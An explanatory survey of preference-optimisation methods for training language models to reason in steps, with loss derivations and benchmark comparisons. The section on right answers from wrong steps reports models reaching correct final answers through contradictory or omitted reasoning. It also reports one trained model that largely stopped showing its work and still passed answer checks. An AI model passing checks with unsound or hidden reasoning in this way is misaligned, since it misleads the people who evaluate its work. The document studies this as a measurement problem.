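# Chain-of-thought preference optimisation and how its robustness and error-correction gains are measured

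## What is chain-of-thought preference optimisation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Chain-of-thought preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models to solve problems that take several steps. The training data are preference pairs, each containing one sound piece of reasoning (the chosen text) and one unsound piece (the rejected text) for the same problem. Training makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text, so that the model tends to take sound steps on new problems. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

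A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write such steps by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. Scores on word problems rose, and in some cases more than doubled. In a typical problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Mark starts the day with 14 buttons, Shane gives him three times that number, and Sam then takes half of what Mark has. A model that reasons in steps might write that Shane gave 14 × 3 = 42 buttons, that Mark then had 42 + 14 = 56, that Sam took 56 ÷ 2 = 28, and that Mark has 28 left.

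Writing the steps out does not make them correct. The model is still producing likely next tokens, as Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, and a fluent step can be false. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the button problem to show the effect of a single error. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the first two steps with 54 in place of 56. The model halved 54 correctly and answered 27, without recomputing the wrong number.

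Near misses of this kind are common. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by Google's LaMDA 137B model and found that 46% were correct except for a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

### Why early mistakes matter

Suppose a solution takes six steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the model never repairs an error. The chance that all six steps are right is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, so roughly a quarter of solutions fail, although the model errs only once in twenty steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same relationship to calculate how long a task can get before success falls to a given rate $s$. With step accuracy $p$, that length is $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. The chance of a flawless solution drops below one half at the 14th step when step accuracy is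 95%, and at the 69th when it is 99%.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that errors are never corrected. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, then show that the one about independent, constant failure is wrong for many models. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and changed the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models also had this problem, even above 200 billion parameters.

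*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this effect. If a step fails at rate $\bar{q}$ after a clean start, and earlier errors raise later failure rates through a coefficient $c$, then step $t$ fails at a rate of roughly $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$. With a 5% base rate and $c$ = 0.1, the sixth step fails about 8% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper does not fit the formula to data. The 74% chance of a flawless solution still holds if the 95% describes steps taken after correct ones, since a flawless solution has no earlier errors to affect later steps. In the other 26% of cases, one mistake now makes further mistakes more likely.

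Some of that 26% still ends in a correct answer, because real models sometimes recover from errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let seven models each begin a solution, had another model insert an error, and let the original model continue. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the smallest model, Command R7B, fell from 88.0% without the inserted error to 10.8% with it. LLaMA 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, while DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. So 74% is a lower bound, and how far a model exceeds it depends heavily on the model.

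### What imitation leaves out

The plainest way to improve a model's reasoning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): collect correct worked solutions and train the model to imitate them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the objective as maximising, over all the given solutions,

$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the given solution, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$. At each position, training makes the solution's next token more likely.

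Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "56" lowers the total probability of the alternatives at that point in that text. But the objective doesn't distinguish "54", which makes the answer wrong, from "fifty-six", which is harmless. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Hong and colleagues in which SFT raised the probability of undesirable outputs along with that of the preferred ones. A likely reason is that wrong solutions share most of their wording and layout with right ones, so training on right solutions makes wrong ones more probable too.

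Another problem with SFT is exposure bias, a mismatch between the text the model continues from in training and in use. During SFT, every prefix (the problem plus the steps already written) comes from a correct solution, but in use the model continues from its own steps, some of which are wrong.

The problem predates today's language models. It arose in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert encounters. Over $T$ steps, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, rather than $T\epsilon$, because its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it has no examples of what to do there. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the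 learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, and retrains on everything collected so far. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to $T$, as long as the learner can easily recover from a single mistake.

Sequence models had the same flaw because of teacher forcing, the practice of training each prediction on the true preceding words. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces this practice to Williams and Zipser (1989). In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues tried a direct fix. For each word in training, they chose at random whether the model continued from the true previous word or from its own guess, and they made its own guesses more likely as training went on. On image captions, a score for overlap with human captions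 rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words in place of the model's guesses gave only 29.2, so it mattered that the errors were the model's own.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and identified a problem with this kind of fix. Suppose the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The training target at the next position is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice. Training on flawed prefixes helps only if the target is a sensible continuation of them.

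In *DiffCoT*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the diagnosis to whole reasoning steps, arguing that the model trains on correct prefixes but then has to reason from imperfect ones. Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment fits this account, except that Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were no less accurate after a history full of errors. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, which would explain the exception, but the setup also removed the earlier thinking from the history, which may also have helped.

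### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) supplies the contrast that imitation lacks. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human tastes in summaries and dialogue, not for mathematics. The usual method until then, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trained a separate reward model on people's comparisons and then trained the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, a number that training pushes down. For one preference pair the loss is

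$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

and training averages it over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen text and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole text $y$ under the model in training, which is the product of its token probabilities.
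- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it stood before DPO.
- $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log ratio of these two probabilities, and therefore the change in the text's log-probability since training began.
- β (beta) scales these changes.
- σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

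The quantity to which σ is applied is the margin: how much more the chosen text has gained than the rejected one, times β.

The derivation starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Find the model with the highest average reward $r(x, y)$, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). This problem has an exact solution:

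$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards texts with high reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

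They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one text is preferred to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Because both texts answer the same prompt $x$, their $Z(x)$ terms are equal and cancel. The probability of the observed preference then depends only on the two log ratios, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss. Methods that compare single steps get the shared prompt this requires by moving the earlier steps into the prompt.

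At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Suppose training then raises the chosen solution's log-probability by 2, making it about seven times as probable as it was, and lowers the rejected one's by 3, making it about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474. With β = 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of about 0.079. Moving further from the reference would then reduce the loss only slightly, which is why a larger β keeps the model closer to it.

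The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. Its weight is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. In the worked pair, this weight (excluding β) has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

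The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes. Changes of −1 for the correct solution and −6 for the incorrect one give the same loss, 0.474, as changes of +2 and −3, even though the correct solution has become less likely in the first case. This is one source of DPO's trouble with whole solutions. The loss on a pair also keeps shrinking as the margin widens, without ever reaching zero. When people judge the texts, conflicting votes on similar texts limit how far the margin grows. A check against the right answer always gives the same result, so β and the length of training have to limit the margin instead.

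### Three choices that separate the methods

Methods for chain-of-thought preference optimisation largely share this loss or a close relative of it. The differences lie in what goes into the pairs.

Methods differ in how much text they compare. Rafailov and colleagues compare complete responses, so if a six-step solution goes wrong at step five, the rejected text includes four good steps, which the loss also penalises. Lai and colleagues compare single steps, pairing the first wrong step with a correct one from the same point. Cao and colleagues compare a better and a worse version of a window containing several recent steps and the next one, so the chosen text can include rewritten versions of steps the model has already produced.

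Researchers can build the preference pairs by sampling solutions from the model itself and checking the answers, taking text from people or a stronger model, or planting errors in correct solutions. Lai and colleagues use GPT-4 or human readers to locate the first error but let the model write the correct replacement, because its own text worked better in training than text from people or GPT-4. Cao and colleagues search over many possible next steps and rank them using either a reward model or rollouts, which are sampled continuations to a final answer. With rollouts, a step's score is the share that end correctly. Planted errors are easy to produce and come with exact labels, but they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes unaided. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) therefore measures correction separately for planted errors and for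 the model's own.

The last choice is whether the prefix is clean or flawed, which determines whether a method addresses exposure bias. In Step-DPO the prefix contains only correct steps, so the model learns to avoid a first mistake but gets no practice continuing after one. Whole-solution DPO does include text written after a mistake, but only on the rejected side, so the model learns to avoid that text without being shown a good continuation. DiffCoT uses a mixed prefix, with clean early steps followed by partly flawed ones inside the window, and its chosen text is an improved version of the flawed part. In principle this answers the objection of Ranzato and colleagues, because the target is now a response to the error.

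### Three meanings of "robustness"

Papers in this area claim robustness for largely unrelated results. When Cao and colleagues report "robust gains", they partly mean that accuracy improves on several backbones, the models they apply the method to. This is a claim about the training method, and a model could benefit from it without ever repairing an error.

Elsewhere, robustness means tolerance of changes to the input. Wei and colleagues call their prompting robust because it works with examples by different writers and in different orders. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Aravindan and Kejriwal discuss, tests this tolerance by altering the names or the logical structure of word problems. Models that solve the original often fail on the variant. Aravindan and Kejriwal also cite a test in which single-character typos cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%.

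Their own experiments test how well a model recovers from an error in its reasoning. They leave the problem unchanged, make one of the reasoning steps wrong, and measure the robustness ratio, which is accuracy after the corrupted prefix divided by accuracy after the clean one. This is the sense of robustness relevant to exposure bias.

Ordinary benchmark accuracy does not show whether a model is making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them. The six-step model described earlier gets each step right 95% of the time and solves 74% of problems. If training raises its step accuracy to 97%, it solves 83% without correcting any mistakes. It also solves 83% if step accuracy stays at 95% but it learns to recover in 37% of the solutions where it makes a mistake. To show that a method improves error correction, a test has to start the model from a wrong step.

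## What happens when whole solutions are compared?

The simplest way to build preference pairs needs only problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the known one, so nobody has to read the steps. DPO then trains on pairs made of a solution with the correct answer, as the chosen text, and one with a wrong answer, as the rejected text.

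Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, using the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one, and dropped problems that the model never got wrong. They formed ten pairs from each remaining problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000.

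On mathematics, DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions gave a worse model than SFT on the right ones alone. DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K's test problems from 55.6% to 61.8%, but SFT reached 65.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SFT raised accuracy from 12.5% to 16.8%, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 12.4%. DPO did better than SFT only on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions (82.8% against 79.8%).

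*DiARC* (2026) still uses this method. It applies DPO to correct and incorrect answers to abstract puzzles (a different ARC), on the grounds that many wrong answers are plausible but break the puzzle's rule.

### How a correct solution loses probability

With β = 0.1, log-probability changes of −1 for the correct solution and −6 for the wrong one give a margin of 0.5, the same as changes of +2 and −3. In the first case, however, the correct solution keeps only 37% of its original probability, and the wrong one keeps 0.25%. Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability has moved to texts outside the pair, whose probabilities do not enter the loss.

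*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign when the probability moves to equally good texts and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions that differ only in wording, so accuracy need not fall when one of them becomes less likely. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K run, the chosen solutions became less likely during plain DPO, but accuracy rose by six points. Their probability fell more steeply when DPO started from a model already fine-tuned on them, and the resulting model scored slightly lower (60.3%).

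*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that late in DPO training, the chosen texts stopped gaining while the rejected ones fell sharply. It concludes that a relative ranking doesn't suit reasoning, where an answer is either right or wrong.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the logarithm to explain why the loss falls by lowering the probability of the rejected solution rather than raising that of the correct one. In their example, the chosen text starts with probability 0.4 and the rejected text with 0.1. Raising the chosen text's probability to 1 adds only ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 to the difference in log-probability changes. Cutting the rejected text's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6, and further cuts add more without limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because a real solution of a hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability and has plenty of room to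 rise.

The other part of the explanation is that right and wrong solutions overlap. Both kinds of solution to the button problem might contain "14 × 3 = 42", and training pushes its probability up in the right solution and down in the wrong one. If the two solutions open with exactly the same tokens, the pushes on that opening cancel. After the first difference they no longer cancel exactly, because the same words follow different text. Pushing down the probability of a sound step in the wrong solution can then also make that step less likely in the right one.

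*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls this gradient entanglement and measures it. The updates from preferred and dispreferred texts opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or assistant dialogues. On MATH, the wrong solutions also produced consistently larger gradients than the right ones, so they tended to dominate the updates. *DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise identifies similarity between the two texts as an important cause of the falling probabilities.

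### Two repairs from 2024

Pang and colleagues' remedy was to add an imitation term for the chosen solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution and α is the weight of the new term. They used α = 1 and β = 0.1. For a 100-token solution, a log-probability change of −1 now adds 0.01 to the loss and a change of +2 subtracts 0.02, so the two cases above no longer have equal losses. The difference is small, but it always favours raising the probability of the correct solution.

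On the same first-round pairs, the combined loss reached 73.1% on GSM8K, against 61.8% for plain DPO. It made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely, whereas SFT had raised the likelihood of both almost equally. Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure. Each new model wrote fresh solutions and served as the starting point and reference for the next round. GSM8K accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in successive rounds. Three rounds raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge. These scores are now of historical interest because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model a tenth of the size, gets about 92% on GSM8K as released.

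Pal and colleagues proposed the other repair, DPO-Positive, in the same year. It leaves DPO alone while the chosen text is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and subtracts a penalty from the margin when it is less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))]\big)$$

With λ = 5, an illustrative value, changes of +2 and −3 still give a margin of 0.5. Changes of −1 and −6 now give 0.1 × (5 − 5) = 0, so the loss stays at 0.693, its value before training.

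Cho and colleagues object that a larger fall in the rejected solution can still outweigh the penalty. If the rejected solution falls by 11 instead of 6, the margin returns to 0.5 even though the correct solution is still down by 1. In a toy task they ran, DPO-Positive stopped the probability of the chosen answers from falling but barely raised it.

They also criticise the imitation term. They calculate that, with β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes the chosen text up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and that its share grows as the margin between the chosen and rejected text widens. That calculation leaves out the division by length in Pang and colleagues' formula. For a 100-token solution, the imitation term's weight is 0.01, while the DPO term's is 0.05 at the start of training. The imitation term outweighs the DPO term only when the margin passes about 2.2.

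Later comparisons don't show that either repair works reliably. Oh and colleagues trained three small backbones on sampled solutions to MATH problems, tuned the settings of each method, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Backbone | Untrained | SFT | DPO | DPO + imitation term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 40.79 | 47.85 | 45.30 | 44.94 |
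| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.73 | 45.58 | 45.65 | 47.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.66 | 29.49 | 25.04 |

Plain DPO beat both repairs, DPO-Positive and the imitation term, on the first backbone. DPO-Positive came first on the second backbone but severely hurt performance on the third. In Cho and colleagues' own GSM8K test, DPO-Positive scored 29.0%, plain DPO 27.5% and the imitation term 26.9%, but the test used a single run per method and a model of only 0.5 billion parameters.

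*Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also did not reproduce the eleven-point advantage that Pang and colleagues found for the imitation term. After one round of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answer-checked pairs, GSM8K accuracy was 79.1% with the term and 79.8% without it. The training used β = 0.5 and a lower learning rate, which may have kept plain DPO from reducing the probability of correct solutions as much.

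Oh and colleagues' method targets the wrong solutions instead. It predicts where training is heading and weakens the updates from wrong solutions before they grow large. Its averages on the three backbones were 51.77, 49.39 and 30.86, the best on each. It modifies a simpler reinforcement-learning loss, not DPO, so the comparison with DPO involves more than one change. But a test on Qwen3-4B-Base supports the diagnosis. Reweighting only the wrong solutions raised the average from 46.26 with the simpler loss alone to 47.89, while reweighting only the right ones made training collapse and the average fell to 18.56.

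### Old pairs and fresh pairs

Offline training collects all its pairs before it starts, while online training keeps collecting new ones from the model as it changes. Pang and colleagues took an intermediate approach, training in rounds with fresh pairs for each. To check whether later rounds helped only because they added data, they doubled the number of pairs in the first round. This gave 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after a second round with fresh pairs.

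Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024), in *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, compared SFT with preference methods on a 3-billion-parameter model that can call a calculator. They trained it on Ape210K, a set of over 200,000 problems it had already seen, and also tested it on five other problem sets. Offline, SFT did about as well as the preference methods. With β = 0.9, offline DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 43.2% to 37.2%, but restricting the size of the weight updates raised it to 45.9%.

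Online DPO with the same β reached 49.1% on GSM8K. It beat offline DPO on four of the five unfamiliar sets, by as much as 18 points on the short word problems of MAWPS, and the small drop on the fifth was well within the margin of error. Online SFT improved on Ape210K more than DPO did (41.2% against 37.9%) but fell to 27.4% on GSM8K. On AQuA-RAT, a multiple-choice set, it fell from 37.8% to 7.9% because the model stopped following the answer format, which the preference methods preserved. The rejected solutions therefore seem to have mattered most for problems unlike the training set.

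Fresh data wasn't the only difference between those runs. Offline DPO converged in about two hours and the online experiments took 15 to 30 days, so the online models also had much more training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated freshness better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied only how often the copy that writes the solutions receives the latest weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, was:

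| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (standard error) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 (1.2) |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 (1.1) |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 (1.2) |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 58.1 (1.3) |

Offline DPO trails by about five points on the best runs. The differences among the last four rows are within the noise, so occasional refreshing was enough. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried the imitation term with fresh pairs and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the chosen solutions losing little probability even without it. Fresh pairs may prevent much of the problem that the 2024 repairs were meant to fix, at least on this one backbone.

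As the model improves, repeated collection yields fewer mistakes to learn from. Pang and colleagues' supply of ARC-Challenge pairs shrank from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, and they sampled more randomly in later rounds to get enough wrong solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the model's choice of next token became much less varied during online training, and their attempts to prevent this did not resolve it.

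### Choosing pairs by more than the answer

Eight right and eight wrong solutions to a problem make 64 possible pairs, and checking answers gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. Yang and colleagues choose among them by what they call probability consistency. For each wrong solution, they find the correct solutions closest to it in wording. They line up the tokens that each of these shares with the wrong solution and compare the probabilities the model gave each token in the two texts. A token's score is the smaller probability divided by the larger, so 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.67. They add up these scores and divide by the length of the wrong solution to get the pair's score, then choose the correct solution with the highest score as the partner. They also multiply the pair's loss, which includes Pang and colleagues' imitation term, by this score.

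Yang and colleagues present this as a measure of a solution's internal logic, but it doesn't check whether any step is true. A high score means that the two solutions share a lot of text and that the model was about equally confident of that text in both. In practice, the method favours wrong solutions that closely resemble correct ones. This should make the decisive difference easier to learn, but it also selects the overlapping pairs to which *DPO-Shift* attributes falling probabilities.

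After two rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method scored 82.8% on GSM8K, compared with 81.1% for pairs chosen by answer alone and 81.6% for pairs chosen by majority vote, which treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. On MATH-500, the scores were 33.2%, 30.6% and 32.2% respectively. The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 0.3 points on GSM8K over either alternative and 0.4 points on MATH-500 over answer-only pairs, or two problems out of 500.

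Most of the benefit on Llama seems to come from the loss rather than from how the pairs are selected. When Yang and colleagues trained with plain DPO on each of the three kinds of pairs, GSM8K accuracy was 81.9% for pairs selected by consistency, 81.7% for those selected by answers alone and 81.3% for those selected by votes. With roughly 1,300 test problems, the standard error of each score is about one point.

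### Right answers from wrong steps

Checking only the final answer can mislabel the reasoning. In the button problem, a model might write that Shane gave 14 × 3 = 42 buttons and Sam took 14 of them, leaving 42 − 14 = 28. This solution omits the 14 buttons Mark started with and gets Sam's share wrong, but its final answer is correct, so it becomes a chosen text. DPO then trains the model to favour the false steps, and the imitation term and the DPO-Positive penalty both discourage lowering their probability. Conversely, a solution with one slip at the end is rejected as a whole, including its correct steps, and this problem motivated Step-DPO.

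Models guess correctly most often when a question has few options. Suppose a model solves a four-option question in 40% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. It answers correctly 55% of the time, and 27% of its correct answers are guesses. If it solves the question in only 10% of attempts, 69% of its correct answers are guesses. A model that only guessed would still get seven or eight of 30 samples right on average. The labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest questions. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with ARC-Challenge and note that accuracy rose anyway. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice problems from their training data because a model can learn to pick an option without any useful reasoning.

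Free-form answers are harder to get right by luck, but a correct one can still come from unsound steps. Kadlčík and Štefánik read 20 correctly answered GSM8K solutions from each of three models. In the original model, 20% contained a step that contradicted earlier ones, and 30% contained text they could not understand. After online training with KTO, a relative of DPO that was their best method overall, both figures were 30%. The rise from four contradictory solutions to six is too small to show that training made the reasoning worse. But there is no sign that the reasoning improved, even though accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.2% to 52.7%.

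The model trained with online SFT had contradictory steps in only 5% of its correct solutions, because it had largely stopped showing its work. All 20 solutions lacked part of the reasoning, and six gave only a result. Such solutions pass an answer check in training and count as correct on a benchmark that scores only final answers.

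## How do step-level methods choose which steps to reward?

An answer check gives one verdict on a whole solution, whereas step-level methods need a verdict on individual steps. Most of them keep the DPO loss and apply it at a point inside the solution. After the steps $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$, the model could continue with a better step $s_w$ or a worse one $s_l$, and the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(s_w) - \Delta(s_l)]\big)$$

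Here $\Delta(s)$ is how much the log-probability of step $s$, given the prefix, has changed since training began. In the button problem, the prefix might be the problem followed by "Shane gave Mark 14 × 3 = 42 buttons". The chosen step could then be "Mark had 42 + 14 = 56" and the rejected step "Mark had 42 + 14 = 54".

A dataset of problems with known answers doesn't say which of two steps is better. The methods differ mainly in who or what decides.

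### Pairs from a search tree

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own judgments to choose steps. The method starts from tree-of-thought prompting, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning before it answers. The model writes ten candidates for the first step. For each one, it writes a short justification and a verdict on whether the step helps to answer the question. The verdict is either "likely", worth 10 points, or "impossible", worth 1. Because these verdicts vary, Zhang and colleagues sample them repeatedly, shuffle the worked examples in the prompt, and average the points. The search keeps the five best candidates and extends them in the same way until it reaches a final answer.

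Every step on the path that the search selects becomes a chosen step. The other candidates that the model wrote from the same prefix become the rejected steps. The scores guide the search but don't label the pairs directly, so a step can be chosen even if a rejected candidate scored higher. Zhang and colleagues also tried rejecting only the lowest-scoring candidates, or only those that scored below the chosen step, and found minimal differences.

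The procedure uses no correct answers at all. About 200 questions gave roughly 6,500 pairs, on which they trained three backbones with β = 0.1. The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets, compared with SFT on the selected paths and with running the full tree search for every test question:

| Backbone | SFT on selected paths | Step pairs (DPO) | Tree search on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
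| Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 47.8 |

Training on step pairs beat the untrained backbones by 4.3 points on average. It roughly matched tree search, which took about 57 times as long per question. The rejected steps seem to matter, since SFT on the same selected paths produced a smaller gain.

Only one of the seven datasets, SVAMP, tests mathematics, and it consists of short arithmetic word problems. The other six test factual questions or fact-checking. The largest gap between the two training methods was on SVAMP, where Mistral 7B scored 69.3% after training on step pairs and 59.0% after SFT. But Zhang and colleagues used at most 300 test questions per dataset, so a single score has a standard error of nearly three points.

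### The first wrong step

Lai and colleagues designed Step-DPO to target the model's first mistake in a solution. They have the model solve problems with known answers in numbered steps and keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong. GPT-4 or a human checks each one from the start and stops at the first wrong step. That step becomes the rejected text, and the correct steps before it become the prefix.

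These methods get the chosen text by sampling new continuations from the same prefix, keeping those that reach the right answer, and taking the first step of one of them. A continuation can start with a false step and still end correctly, so GPT-4 or a person may have to filter out bad replacements. If no continuation reaches the right answer, there is no pair, so the data cover only mistakes the model can already avoid some of the time.

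The result was about 10,000 pairs. Lai and colleagues report that these pairs and fewer than 500 training steps can add nearly 3 points on MATH for models above 70 billion parameters. The step count follows from their settings. With 128 pairs per update, the four passes that they used for models above 30 billion parameters take about 310 updates. The 7-billion-parameter models had eight passes, or about 625. Their results were:

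| Backbone | Parameters | MATH before | MATH after | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL | 7B | 51.7 | 53.2 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 7B | 52.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 7B | 54.8 | 55.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 32B | 54.9 | 56.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 57B | 54.6 | 56.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 70B | 56.9 | 59.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 72B | 61.7 | 64.7 | +1.0 |
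| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 72B | 69.4 | 70.8 | +1.6 |

With 5,000 test problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the individual gains at 7 billion parameters are hard to distinguish from noise, though all eight backbones improved. Larger models tended to gain more, which Lai and colleagues suggest is because SFT had left more of their potential unused. Size can't be the only factor, because Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, gained only 1.4 points.

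Two smaller experiments test the design. The first compares Step-DPO with whole-solution DPO. With 5,000 pairs, DPO raised Qwen2-7B-SFT's score on MATH from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. Qwen2-72B-SFT scored 61.7% before training, 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The second experiment compares replacement steps written by GPT-4 with those written by the model itself. On the 7B backbone, GPT-4's corrections gave 55.1% and the model's own gave 55.8%. Lai and colleagues argue that text from another author is so improbable under the model that its probability is hard to raise through training. This is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of 35 problems out of 5,000 on one backbone.

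### A weight for every step

Step-DPO doesn't use any steps after the first mistake, and it needs GPT-4 or a person to find that mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove both limitations by training a process reward model to score every step, then using the scores to weight each step when comparing whole solutions.

For their reward model, Xu and colleagues label every step 1 if its solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This requires no rollouts, whereas the usual automatic method runs several from each step and uses their success rate as the label. With 32 solutions of six steps each and eight rollouts per step, the usual method would generate 1,536 extra continuations for one problem.

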